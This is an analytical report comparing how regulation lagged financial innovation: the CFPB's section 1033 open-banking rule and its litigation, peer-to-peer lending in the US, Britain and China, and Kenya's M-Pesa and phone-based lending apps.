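The rule covered credit cards and the accounts protected by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, mainly current and savings accounts. Banks with at least $850 million in assets had to share 24 months of transactions, free of charge, with companies the customer authorised. The largest would start in April 2026 and the smallest in April 2030. An authorisation lasted at most a year unless the customer renewed it.

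The strictest provisions limited secondary use, meaning any use of the data beyond what the customer signed up for. A company could collect, use and keep only what was "reasonably necessary to provide the consumer's requested product or service". The CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations* says that targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data are not part of any other product. For example, a budgeting app could sort a customer's spending into categories but could not use that data to pick which loans to advertise to her. The words "any other" seem to let a company offer advertising as a separate product that a customer deliberately chooses.

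This closes part of the gap that data brokers found in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the limits apply whether the company wants the data for lending or marketing. But the rule did not ban screen scraping, as Sidley's *CFPB Releases Final Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) pointed out. Akoya, an American data network whose owners have included large banks, argued that companies could keep scraping to avoid the rule's requirements and the banks' oversight.

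### The banks' lawsuit

On the day the CFPB finished the rule, the Bank Policy Institute, the Kentucky Bankers Association and a Kentucky bank called Forcht sued to block it, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. Dodd-Frank's definition of a consumer includes a representative acting for that person, and the CFPB took "representative" to cover an app the customer had authorised. The banks read the word more narrowly, to mean somebody with a closer duty to the customer, such as a guardian or trustee. On that reading, section 1033 gives apps no right of access.

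The CFPB's rule, *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. In May the CFPB's new leadership told the court that the agency's own rule was "unlawful and should be set aside". By then the Financial Technology Association, which represents financial technology companies, or fintechs, had joined the case to defend the rule in the agency's place.

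In July the CFPB said it would rewrite the rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that it did so partly because aggregators and fintechs lobbied it after some banks announced that they would charge high fees for data if the rule disappeared. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), published in August, contains 36 questions about who counts as a representative, whether banks may charge for data, and how to protect security and privacy. The CFPB hoped to finish a new rule by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*.

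The old deadlines still applied, although the court had already postponed them by 90 days, moving the first to 30 June 2026. The banks said they would have to spend heavily to comply with a rule that would never apply (Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB's open banking rule*). On 29 October 2025 Judge Danny Reeves barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finished the new one (Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*). He found that the rule probably exceeded the agency's authority and was arbitrary. The ruling was preliminary, and the appeal is on hold while the CFPB revises the rule.

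A funding shortage then caused further delay. In late 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, told a court that the agency would run out of money in early 2026, and officials planned a faster procedure that could skip the usual public comments (Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*). After the CFPB lost a court case over its funding and received $145 million, it returned to the full procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

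By August 2026 the CFPB had sent a proposed rule to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication. Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. After publishing it, the agency must still collect comments and write a final rule. Experts interviewed for *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) said that either the banks or the fintechs would sue, depending on what the rule says about fees.

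### Who should pay

Banks argue that they should be able to charge for API access because they bear the cost of building the APIs, keeping them secure and answering every request, while aggregators sell the resulting data to apps. Such charges are common in other industries, and the banks say nothing in section 1033 forbids them. JPMorgan Chase also complained about the volume of requests. In a memo that CNBC reported in July 2025, the bank counted 1.89 billion requests in a month and said that customers had started only 13% of them. The rest were mostly automatic refreshes under a permission the customer had given once.

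Fintechs reply that the data belongs to customers, who have a legal right to it, and that banks could make that right worthless if they can charge whatever they like for access. They expect customers to bear the cost or small companies to be driven out of the market. In an August 2025 letter quoted by Payments Dive, the payments company Stripe accused the largest banks of "extortionate pricing".

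The fintechs' strongest evidence is JPMorgan's reported pricing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bank planned to charge payment companies the most. Payments made directly from a bank account compete with cards, on which banks earn fees. Sending a balance to a payment company probably costs about the same as sending it to a budgeting app, so the higher price looks more like a way to protect card income than to recover costs. The bank could answer that payments bring more fraud, but that would justify a charge based on measured losses.

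The CFPB was reportedly considering a compromise in June 2026 in which banks would answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. If the limit were 30 a month per customer, an app that checks a balance four times a day would make about 120 requests and pay for about 90, while one that confirms an account once would pay nothing. This would address JPMorgan's complaint about automatic refreshes, but without a cap on the price of paid requests, a bank could still make a competitor's service too expensive to run. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center of Section*, most of the 2024 rule's other duties could survive the rewrite.

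### What filled the gap

While the CFPB worked on its rule, banks and aggregators made their own agreements. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a contract under which Plaid pays for access, but they did not disclose the terms. By April 2026, JPMorgan had contracts covering all the aggregator traffic on its API, and Truist had just agreed to move its customers from passwords to tokens, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026). ChatGPT began reading bank accounts through Plaid in 2026, using connections governed by such contracts.

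The contracts between banks and aggregators settle who pays after a breach, what insurance the aggregator carries and whether the bank may audit it. They have probably made many customers safer by replacing stored passwords. But the customer is not a party to these contracts, usually cannot read them and may be unable to enforce them. Banks and aggregators also have little reason to bargain over whether an app may use a customer's data for advertising, unless that use affects their own business.

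The Financial Data Exchange, a group of banks, aggregators and fintechs, publishes a technical standard for APIs. The CFPB has formally recognised the group as a qualified standard-setter. PCBB (2026), a bank that serves community banks, explains that adoption is uneven because small banks mostly depend on their software suppliers for it. No American bank has to use the standard, unlike the nine British banks, which must use theirs.

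Scraping has continued where banks and aggregators have not reached agreements. In October 2025 Wells Fargo sent two letters demanding that Trustly, an aggregator, stop scraping its customers' data and using the bank's logo, and PNC also told Trustly to stop scraping. American Banker reported in April 2026 that Trustly had dropped the Wells Fargo logo but was still scraping the bank's data. Akoya wants scraping banned. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would instead protect it as an alternative to the banks' APIs. Aggregators would have to explain the risks and let customers opt out, and banks could not block scraping for customers who stayed in. The bill would stop banks from using their APIs to control access to the data, but aggregators would continue to use customers' passwords.

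### The Plaid settlement

In lawsuits that began in 2020, users of apps such as Venmo accused Plaid of designing login windows to look like their banks' own, with the same logos and colours, so that people did not realise they were giving their passwords to a third company. They also said that Plaid collected years of transactions when an app needed only to confirm an account. Two banks, TD and PNC, sued Plaid separately, alleging that it had imitated their branding.

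Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million, and a federal court in California gave the settlement final approval in July 2022. The payment averaged roughly 59 cents for each of the approximately 98 million class members before legal costs. Only members who filed a claim received money, and they got more than that.

The changes in Plaid's conduct probably mattered more. Plaid agreed to delete certain transaction data that apps had not asked for, store less data in future and explain its role more clearly during login. It also had to tell users about Plaid Portal, a website where they can view and disconnect linked apps. These terms resemble the limits on collection and the right to withdraw consent in the 2024 rule, and came more than two years earlier. But they bound only Plaid, and because the case settled, no court decided whether the practices were illegal.

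State governments may now do more of the regulating. Bills introduced in New York in March 2026 would ban access fees and limit secondary use much as the federal rule does. They would go further by covering small businesses and every consumer financial product, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bills were still in committee in June. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the court's order restrains only the CFPB. State attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the federal rule themselves, though a judge who shared Reeves's doubts about the rule would be unlikely to agree.

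### Three jurisdictions, three different lags

| Date | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | By 2005, with Sofort | Early 2000s | 1999 |
| Mass use | Early 2010s, a rough estimate | January 2020, with 1 million users of open banking | About 2009, when the budgeting app Mint alone had over 1 million users |
| First formal act by a regulator | January 2013, draft recommendations from the European Central Bank | August 2016, the competition authority's final report | February 2001, federal guidance for banks that offered aggregation |
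| Binding rules in force | January 2018, with technical standards in September 2019 | January 2018, with technical standards in September 2019 | January 2025 on paper, but the CFPB cannot enforce them |

The EU's lag was somewhere between five and eight years. Britain's was minus two, because its rules came before the apps had millions of users. That figure makes Britain look slightly earlier than it was, since some British budgeting apps were scraping accounts before 2018, and nobody has a good count of their customers. Still, most of today's users arrived after the rules and through connections that the rules created, so Britain does not fit the usual pattern of regulation following a product.

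American regulators were the first to act but have taken the longest. The 2001 guidance came within two years of launch, but it covered how banks should manage their own aggregation services and did not apply to independent aggregators. Counting from 2009, the lag had reached about seventeen years by December 2026 and was still growing.

Technology explains little of the difference, since the APIs are much the same everywhere. Britain's competition authority had the power to order nine named banks to build and pay for a system, and used that power before many companies depended on a different arrangement. Congress instead created a broadly worded right and left a new agency, the CFPB, to put it into practice and decide who could use it and who would pay. By the time the CFPB decided, banks and aggregators had valuable businesses that depended on the decision, and control of the agency was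 about to change.

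## Peer-to-peer lending in the United States, Britain and China

Peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money to strangers through a website and earn interest, also developed under very different rules in several countries. The first platforms opened in Britain and the United States in 2005 and in China in 2007. American officials applied a law from 1933, and British officials wrote new rules at the industry's request. Chinese officials wrote almost no rules until 2016, and every platform there had closed by late 2020. Chinese investors were then still owed more than 800 billion yuan, about $115 billion. Earlier rules might have saved some of this money, but the three countries differed in many ways besides the timing of their rules.

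### How a platform works and who bears the loss

Prosper, a platform in San Francisco, originally worked as an auction. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, described the process in an order against the company (SEC, 2008). A borrower asked for a three-year loan of $1,000 to $25,000 and named the highest interest rate she would pay. Prosper gave her a credit grade based on a credit bureau's score, but did not verify her income or job. Lenders bid to fund all or part of the loan, and she paid the lowest rate that all the winning bidders would accept. A bank then made the loan and sold it through Prosper to the lenders, who each received a note entitling them to a share of her repayments.

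If a Prosper borrower stopped paying, the lenders bore the entire loss. They had no claim against Prosper and could not pursue the borrower, because the site hid her name. If she defaulted on $10,000 before making any payments, the lenders would lose $10,000, while Prosper would keep its initial fee of $100 to $300 and lose only its 1% annual servicing fee. A platform with many defaults eventually loses its lenders, but it can collect a lot of fees before the defaults become apparent.

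Lenders can reduce the risk by spreading their money across many loans. Someone with $2,500 can buy $25 shares of a hundred loans, so one default costs at most 1% of the total. This offers little protection if the platform grades borrowers badly or a recession hits many of them at once.

Some British platforms set up contingency funds to cover defaults, and many Chinese platforms promised to repay investors themselves. A platform that makes such a promise resembles a bank but lacks a bank's capital and deposit insurance.

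### The United States applies an old law

Prosper made its first loans in November 2005, and its main competitor, LendingClub, followed in June 2007. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register securities with the SEC before selling them to the public, unless an exemption applies. Both companies doubted that the Act covered them, and neither registered its notes at first. LendingClub stopped selling notes in April 2008 in order to register. Prosper kept selling them until October, and on 24 November the SEC ordered it to stop violating the Act.

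The SEC relied on two tests from the Supreme Court. Under one, the *Howey* test, which the SEC later applied to digital tokens, people hold a security if they invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Prosper's lenders met this test because they depended on the company to run the auctions, collect repayments and chase defaulters.

Under the *Reves* test, a note is presumed to be a security unless it closely resembles certain exceptions, such as a note secured by a home mortgage. The factors are why people buy and sell the notes, how widely the seller offers them, what the public would reasonably expect and whether other regulation already protects buyers. The SEC found that nothing protected Prosper's lenders if a borrower lied about her job or Prosper misled them. It therefore treated the lack of specific rules for peer-to-peer lending as a reason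 to apply general securities law.

Prosper settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order imposed no fine, but Prosper paid $1 million to state regulators, according to their association, NASAA. Prosper made no new loans for nine months while it completed its registration.

The Government Accountability Office's *Person-To-Person Lending* (2011) explains what registration involved. Each company had to publish a prospectus describing the notes, the risks and its own operations, and amend it whenever it changed its credit policies. It also had to file details of new notes at least once every business day. The SEC reviewed these disclosures but did not inspect the platforms or judge whether the notes were a good investment.

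By April 2011, twenty states had approved neither company, so their residents could not lend on either platform. Seven others required lenders to have a minimum income or wealth, or capped how much they could invest. Kentucky and Oregon set the cap at 10% of a person's net worth. The platforms only had to ask lenders to confirm that they met these conditions.

SEC staff and the companies agreed that lenders were unlikely to read the daily filings. The filings mattered mainly because an investor who lost money could sue over false information in them. But they also put borrowers' details in a public database. The GAO found that a few borrowers had given the web address of their business, while others had named their city, employer and job title. Someone could have identified these borrowers and read about their debts. The SEC's job was to protect investors, and no single agency was responsible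 for weighing that protection against borrowers' privacy.

### Fewer platforms and larger investors

Registration probably discouraged competitors. A newcomer would have to pay for it before attracting customers, which Prosper and LendingClub had not had to do. One former executive told the GAO that the varying state requirements were a key reason his company left the market. The GAO identified at least fourteen companies that had offered some form of peer-to-peer lending in the United States since 2001, and at least seven were still operating in May 2011. The financial crisis also contributed to the departures. The British company Zopa left the American market in October 2008, mainly because of the state of the credit market.

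Institutions supplied a growing share of the money. LendingClub's investors were mostly individuals until 2012, according to Lo (2016). Securities law may have encouraged the change, because private sales to a few sophisticated investors can be exempt from registration. The platforms could therefore accept money from a hedge fund more easily than from an individual investor in Texas, one of the twenty states that had approved neither platform.

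But institutions also invest far more at a time. In March 2011 the average institution on LendingClub had invested about $207,000, compared with $8,640 for the average individual. LendingClub closed to individual investors at the end of 2020. Britain's three best-known platforms had done the same by 2022, although American registration rules did not apply to them. The law may have hastened the move away from individual investors, but it was probably not the main cause.

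Registration's effect on lenders' returns is also unclear. Before October 2008 Prosper accepted borrowers with credit scores as low as 520, and by March 2011 the average annual return on all its loans since launch was minus 3%. After registering, it required a score of at least 640, although the SEC did not require a minimum, and reported returns above 11% on its newer loans. But those loans had had less time to default, and many of the older ones had come due during a severe recession.

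Registration did not prevent misleading figures either. In the SEC's *Silicon Valley Company Settles Fraud Charge for Misstating Returns to Investors*, an official said Prosper had overstated returns to tens of thousands of investors for almost two years. The SEC fined the company, which again neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Some critics thought the wrong agency was regulating peer-to-peer lending. *The Misregulation of Person-to-Person Lending* (2011), a law review article, proposed putting the newly created CFPB in charge. A single agency could have protected both lenders and borrowers, but the GAO pointed out that nobody yet knew how the bureau would work. The platforms had also already paid to comply with one system and worried about the cost of changing to another.

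### Britain writes rules at the industry's request

In 2011 Zopa, RateSetter and Funding Circle, the leading British platforms, formed a trade association and asked the government to regulate them, according to Future Nexus. They had good commercial reasons to ask, because regulation would reassure cautious savers and a scandal at a careless competitor could damage them all.

The British government announced in November 2012 that it would regulate the platforms, after what a Treasury minister called "representations" from the industry (Parallel Parliament, *Crowdfunding*, 2014). It also wanted the industry to grow, and in December it announced that it would lend to small businesses through peer-to-peer platforms (lovemoney, *Peer-to-peer lenders to offer Government small business loans*, 2012). The same month another minister, Lord Sassoon, told the House of Lords that Britain should study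 the American experience and make sure that regulation did not "kill off" the business (Parallel Parliament, *Finance*, 2012).

The rules took effect on 1 April 2014. The FCA (2014) described them as "primarily a disclosure-based regime". Platforms had to explain the risks fairly, keep customers' money separate from their own and arrange for someone to keep collecting repayments if the platform failed. The FCA considered this last duty necessary because borrowers might stop paying if a platform closed, and no individual lender would have enough money at stake to chase them.

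Platforms also had to hold capital equal to 0.2% of the first £50 million of outstanding loans and 0.15% of the next £200 million, with lower rates above that. A platform with £100 million of loans therefore needed £175,000. For small platforms the minimum was £20,000, rising to £50,000 in 2017. This capital was meant to help a platform survive a shock or close in an orderly way, and could not have covered many bad loans.

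The FCA left out two important protections. The official compensation scheme did not cover investors if a platform failed, and platforms could decide how thoroughly to check borrowers. Some respondents to the consultation warned that the lack of minimum standards was a risk, and that many operators had no experience of lending. The FCA replied that stricter rules could wait until it had seen how the market developed, and promised a review in 2016.

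Even the lighter rules did not fully apply at first. Platforms that already held a consumer credit licence from the previous regulator could continue under an "interim permission", and the capital requirement did not apply until the FCA had fully authorised them. Problems with the underlying legislation prevented the FCA from deciding any platform's application until early 2016.

The FCA took more than two years to authorise the platform MoneyThing, which took on new clients while it waited, according to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026). The Commissioner, who reviews complaints against the FCA, concluded that the delay did not in itself cause investors' losses.

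### Collateral and Lendy

A company called Collateral never had permission. One of its directors, Peter Currie, also ran a pawnbroking firm with an interim permission to lend. In November 2015 he logged in to the FCA's system and changed the name on the pawnbroker's entry to Collateral. The FCA had designed the system to let firms update their details without approval, because its remit had just grown from about 27,000 firms to more than 50,000. Anyone who checked the public register before investing would have found Collateral on it.

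Collateral opened in April 2016 and made loans secured on property and valuables such as jewellery. The FCA was considering the firm's application for full authorisation at the time, but did not notice until 23 November 2017 that it was too new to hold an interim permission. The FCA then waited until 29 January 2018 to correct the register and order the firm to stop its regulated activities. It feared that a sudden closure would hurt investors, and was not yet sure that Currie had acted fraudulently.

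When Collateral entered administration that April, it had 1,132 investors and about £18 million in loans. A court jailed Currie and his brother Andrew in July 2023. Replying to investors' complaints, the FCA admitted it had missed chances to find the false entry and had been too slow to correct it. It offered £500 for the distress, plus small sums for its delays in handling the complaints.

Lendy, which financed property loans, was a different kind of failure because the FCA had authorised it in July 2018. It entered administration in May 2019 with more than £150 million of loans outstanding. One investor told the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2022) that his complaint was about the regulator's decision to approve the firm, not the firm's conduct. In January 2026 the Treasury was still waiting for the results of an investigation into such complaints, according to Parallel Parliament's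 *Lendy* (2026).

The FCA published stricter rules shortly after Lendy failed, but it had begun consulting on them in 2018. From 9 December 2019, new investors who had not taken professional advice could put no more than 10% of their investable assets into peer-to-peer loans. Platforms had to test whether such investors understood the risks, and faced more detailed requirements for assessing borrowers, valuing loans and planning for their own closure. CMS's *Crowdfunding* explains that an investor who had made just two peer-to-peer investments in the past two years could qualify as "sophisticated" and avoid the cap.

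### China allows a boom, then closes the industry

The first Chinese platform, PPDai, opened in Shanghai in 2007. Officials encouraged the industry as a way to get credit to small borrowers whom banks neglected, and more than 3,600 platforms were operating in November 2015 (Tang, 2021, *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms*). Official statements put the peak at about 5,000, perhaps because that figure includes platforms that had already failed. Caixin Global's *China's 3-Year Crackdown Leaves Just 3 P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reports that at the peak 50 million investors had funded more than $150 billion of loans.

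China's banking regulator warned banks about the platforms' risks in 2011, but platforms could open without a specific licence. Some platforms barely lent at all. One of them, Ezubao, started in 2014, advertised high returns and used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. A former manager told state media that about 95% of the projects on the site were fake. About 900,000 investors lost more than $8 billion, according to FinTech Futures' *China culls almost 6,000 P2P lenders in industry crackdown*.

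China's interim measures of August 2016 were the first binding rules for the industry. A platform could introduce borrowers to lenders, but could not pool investors' money, guarantee their returns or raise money for itself. It had to keep customers' funds at a bank and register with the local financial authority. An individual could borrow no more than 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million yuan across all of them. Existing platforms had a year to comply.

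Many did not, and the industry kept growing. The authorities postponed registration in 2018, and hundreds of platforms failed that summer as investors tried to withdraw their money. Outstanding loans fell from 1.3 trillion yuan in June 2018 to 541 billion in November 2019 (Han, 2019, *China's Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking*). That month, regulators told the surviving platforms how to convert into small lenders. Only 29 platforms were left in June 2020, three at the start of November and none by the middle of that month, according to China Banking News.

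Guo Shuqing, then head of the banking and insurance regulator, gave the figure of 800 billion yuan in a television interview, which Chen, Leng and Woo reported for Reuters in August 2020. It is an estimate of what investors were still owed, and some may have recovered money since. By February 2021 the police had recovered about 80 billion yuan in assets, a tenth of that estimate.

### Would earlier rules have prevented the losses?

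| Date | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2005, Prosper | 2005, Zopa | 2007, PPDai |
| Mass use | Not by March 2011, when the two main platforms had about 80,000 lenders | Not by 2019, when about 275,000 people had money on platforms | About 2014, a rough estimate |
| First formal act by a regulator | November 2008, the SEC's order | October 2013, the FCA's consultation | August 2011, a warning to banks |
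| Binding rules in force | None written for the product, but the platforms complied with the 1933 Act from October 2008 and July 2009 | April 2014, tightened in December 2019 | August 2016 |

Britain and the United States acted before the platforms had millions of investors. China's lag was about two years by this measure, compared with five and a half years for buy now, pay later in Britain. But the number of Chinese investors grew so fast that even this short delay led to enormous losses. A short lag can therefore do more harm than a long one if the product is riskier and spreads faster.

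The comparison gives some support to the idea that early rules limit how many people a bad product can hurt. When peer-to-peer lending peaked in China, about one person in 28 had invested. RPC's *FCA announces new rules on peer-to-peer lending* (2019) cites the FCA's estimate of 275,000 investors and 68 providers in Britain, which is about one investor for every 240 people. A licence requirement would almost certainly have stopped thousands of Chinese platforms from opening so quickly.

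But Chinese savers also had more reason to use the platforms. For years the state held down interest on bank deposits, and controls on moving money abroad made foreign investments hard to buy. American savings accounts also paid little, only 0.1% to 1.2% in 2011, when Prosper was reporting returns of 11%, so low interest alone does not explain the boom. But Americans could more easily invest elsewhere. American platforms could also check borrowers' credit scores, while many Chinese borrowers had no credit record.

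Local governments had mixed motives too. A successful platform brought jobs, tax revenue and credit for local businesses, while many of the investors at risk lived in other provinces. The 2016 measures nevertheless gave local authorities much of the work of supervising platforms. Officials who had promoted a company as innovative then had to decide whether to close it.

American investors could sue over a false prospectus, which gave platforms a reason to be careful even without a regulator watching. Chinese investors depended much more on the police, who usually acted after the money was gone. Shutting down platforms may also have increased the losses because, as the FCA said in 2014, borrowers have less reason to repay a lender that is about to close.

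To protect investors, earlier rules would also have had to address the specific problem at each company. Fraud was already a crime in China, so another ban would have added little protection against Ezubao. A duty to keep investors' money at an independent bank, enforced from the start, might have stopped the company from paying earlier investors with newer investors' money. Britain had rules on client money before Collateral opened, but they did not help investors in a firm that had faked its permission. Checking changes to the register would have helped them. Stricter standards for assessing loans might have done more for Lendy's investors, but the FCA had decided in 2014 not to introduce them yet.

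China's measures of August 2016 banned many of the practices that had cost investors money, yet lending kept growing for almost two years. This is the best evidence against relying on early rules alone. If China had written the same measures in 2010, local officials would have had fewer platforms to supervise, but they would still have needed the staff and the will to close the bad ones.

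## Mobile money and phone-based lending in Kenya

In Kenya, two financial products reached millions of people by mobile phone before binding rules for them took effect. M-Pesa, a money transfer service, operated for about seven years under little more than a short letter from the central bank, and it seems to have done its customers little harm. Lending apps had no specific rules for about as long, from roughly 2014 to 2022, and some collected debts by harassing borrowers' friends and relatives.

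### How M-Pesa works

In 2006 only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account. Workers in the cities mostly sent money home with relatives or on buses. Safaricom, a mobile phone company part-owned by Britain's Vodafone, designed M-Pesa to let people send money by text message.

The service depends on agents, who are mostly shopkeepers. Suppose a shopkeeper in Nairobi pays 100,000 shillings into M-Pesa's bank account and receives the same amount in electronic money on her phone. A customer hands her 5,000 shillings in cash, and she sends 5,000 of her electronic money to his phone. He sends 3,000 of it to his mother, who exchanges it for cash with an agent in her village. At every step, the balance in the bank account equals the total electronic money in circulation. None of these steps involves a loan, so no borrower can default.

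### A letter instead of a licence

Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya in August 2006. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study written in close collaboration with the central bank, describes what followed. Officials first had to decide whether M-Pesa was a bank. Their lawyer concluded in January 2007 that it was not, because Safaricom would not lend out customers' money or pay interest on it. The central bank's authority over companies that were not banks was unclear. It had drafted a bill that would give it power over all payment services, but Parliament had not taken up the bill.

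The central bank was at first willing to let M-Pesa launch and regulate it once the bill passed. Safaricom and Vodafone had invested heavily and wanted more certainty, so in February 2007 the acting governor gave them a letter of no objection. In such a letter, the regulator tells a named firm that it will not stop a planned product if the firm meets certain conditions. The letter closely resembles the American no-action letter and is an informal forerunner of the regulatory sandbox.

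The letter set four conditions. Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud and against loss of money or privacy, guard against money laundering, keep records that regulators could inspect, and obey existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers. It also had to send the central bank monthly figures on how people were using the service.

Customers' money went into a trust that a separate company controls under a deed dated 23 January 2007, according to Safaricom's *M-PESA Global Terms and Conditions* (2023). Safaricom could not spend the money, and its creditors should have had no claim on it if the company went bankrupt. The trust gave customers less protection if the bank holding the money failed. Customers could send at most 35,000 shillings (about $450) at a time and 50,000 shillings a day, which made the service less useful to money launderers and limited what a customer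 could lose in one theft.

### The audit of 2008

Safaricom opened M-Pesa in March 2007, and the service had 2.5 million active customers by May 2008. Banks complained that Safaricom was doing banking work without having to meet banks' obligations. Zain, a rival phone company still waiting for permission to launch a new transfer service, accused the central bank of favouring Safaricom. In December 2008 the acting finance minister, John Michuki, ordered the central bank to audit M-Pesa, saying he did not know whether the service would "end up well".

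The central bank was therefore reviewing a service it had approved. The technical evidence was also not fully independent, because Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that tested the system's security, had developed its software. Kenya's Ministry of Finance (2009) said the audit was meant to "clear any doubts in the minds of the public", which sounds as if the aim was more to reassure people than to investigate the service.

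Still, the central bank had plenty of information. In a survey of more than 3,000 customers, over 80% were happy with the service, and the usual complaint was that agents ran out of cash. About a fifth said they used M-Pesa to store money, which worried officials because it made the service look like a bank. Officials checked how long money stayed in accounts and found that only about 60,000 of 4 million accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days. M-Pesa also moved less than 1% as much money as the system banks used for large payments, so its failure would have hurt many people but would probably not have threatened the banks.

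In January 2009 the central bank defended its decision in a newspaper advertisement, and M-Pesa kept operating. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, which finally gave the central bank clear authority over payment companies that were not banks. Kenya's National Treasury issued the detailed rules three years later, in *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014*. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014) reports that the country already had 12.5 million active mobile money customers by March 2014.

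### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

If the central bank had made Safaricom wait for the 2014 rules, Kenyans would have gone seven years without M-Pesa. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of how much the service benefited them. The two economists surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and resurveyed them several times until 2014. They compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre of home between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same area that gained few. Comparing users with non-users would have been unreliable, because users might have been better off anyway.

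Poverty was lower where households had more agents nearby, especially among households headed by women. Those that went from no nearby agents to six had about 18.5% higher consumption per person in 2014 and were 9.2 percentage points less likely to be living on under $1.25 a day. In the whole sample, 43.3% of people were living below that level. Suri and Jack scaled up the average effect to estimate that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

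The evidence for the second figure is weaker than for the first. Researchers who test many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, so Suri and Jack adjusted their results for this. After the adjustment, the fall in extreme poverty and a move out of farming remained clearly significant, but the move of women into business did not.

In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere reject the study almost entirely. They say that it has no control group and that agents may have set up where people were already getting richer. But Suri and Jack had already used households that gained few agents as the comparison, and had found in earlier data that the growth in agents up to 2010 was unrelated to how well off people had been. The critics also point out that many small Kenyan businesses fail within a year. But the study measured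 consumption in 2014, so it would have picked up many of the failures among the households it followed.

Their point about competition is harder to answer. A woman who opens a stall with M-Pesa's help may take customers from a neighbour who lives farther from an agent. The neighbour's loss would widen the gap between them, and Suri and Jack would count it as part of M-Pesa's benefit. The survey also lost many participants. Suri and Jack dropped Nairobi after 2011, and 35% of the other households had left the sample by 2014. The poverty results held up in villages where fewer people had left.

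Bateman and colleagues suggest that the study's funders, which promote mobile finance, may have influenced its results, but offer no direct evidence. In *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, the blogger pgubb calls the research strong and careful but objects to its closing claim that mobile money "causes" economic development. That assessment seems fair. The study is good evidence that M-Pesa helped some poor households, particularly those headed by women, but the figure of 194,000 is much less certain than its precision implies.

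The critics also complain that the study ignored debt. M-Pesa made it possible to lend to somebody within minutes without meeting them, and by the late 2010s many companies were doing so.

### Loans from an app

Tala (2014) and Branch (2015) were among the first lending apps in Kenya. Most of their customers had no credit record, so the apps used data from their phones instead. Applicants installed the app and gave it permission to read their text messages, call log and contacts. M-Pesa confirms every payment by text, so the messages amounted to a bank statement. They showed when applicants got paid, what they spent and how often they ran out of money.

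A statistical model compared this information with the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely he was to repay. Some signals were less obvious than income. Shivani Siroya, Tala's founder, said in a 2016 talk that repayment was 4% higher among people who kept in regular touch with a few close contacts. If the app approved his loan, it sent the money to his M-Pesa account. First loans were small, and borrowers who repaid could get larger ones.

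Phone-based loans were expensive. A 15% fee on a 30-day loan of 2,000 shillings, about $20, would be only 300 shillings, but the annual rate would be about 180%. Lenders could argue that small loans to strangers cost a lot to make and that many borrowers default. The apps also served people whom banks would have turned away.

No agency supervised these lenders, because they did not take deposits and Kenyan banking law applied to companies that did. According to Business Today, the lenders had more than 2 million borrowers by about 2020.

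### Debt collection through the contact list

The data that helped a lender choose its borrowers could also help it collect from them. A lender with a copy of a borrower's contacts could call the borrower's mother, boss or pastor and tell them about the debt. The borrower might pay to avoid the embarrassment, even if the debt was too small to be worth taking to court. The borrower had at least tapped "allow" to share the contacts, but the people listed had not agreed to anything, and many had probably never heard of the lender.

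One of these lenders was Whitepath, which runs the apps Instarcash and Zuricash. CIPIT's *Penalty Notices* says that Kenya's data protection office received up to 150 complaints about the company. Users said that Whitepath had illegally taken their contacts and that its staff had harassed those contacts with calls and messages.

Lenders also reported defaulters to credit bureaus, which could shut a person out of other loans. The consultancy MicroSave estimated that about 2.7 million Kenyans had a negative listing in 2017, about 400,000 of them for debts of less than $2. These figures include customers of banks, which also lent by phone, so they do not show how many people the unregulated apps reported. In April 2020 the central bank barred unregulated lenders from sending information to the bureaus, citing complaints from the public. These lenders could no longer threaten borrowers with a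 negative listing, but they still had the borrowers' contact lists.

### A data law without an office

Kenya's Data Protection Act, a general law against this use of people's data, took effect in November 2019. It required companies to have a lawful basis for using personal data and to tell people that they were collecting it. But the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner did not exist until November 2020, and the regulations on how to file a complaint took effect only in February 2022.

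By the end of September 2022 the office had accepted 555 complaints, 299 of them about digital lenders, according to its announcement that it would audit 40 such lenders (ODPC, 2022). The audit list included Tala, Branch and Whitepath's two apps, but being on it did not mean that a lender had broken the law.

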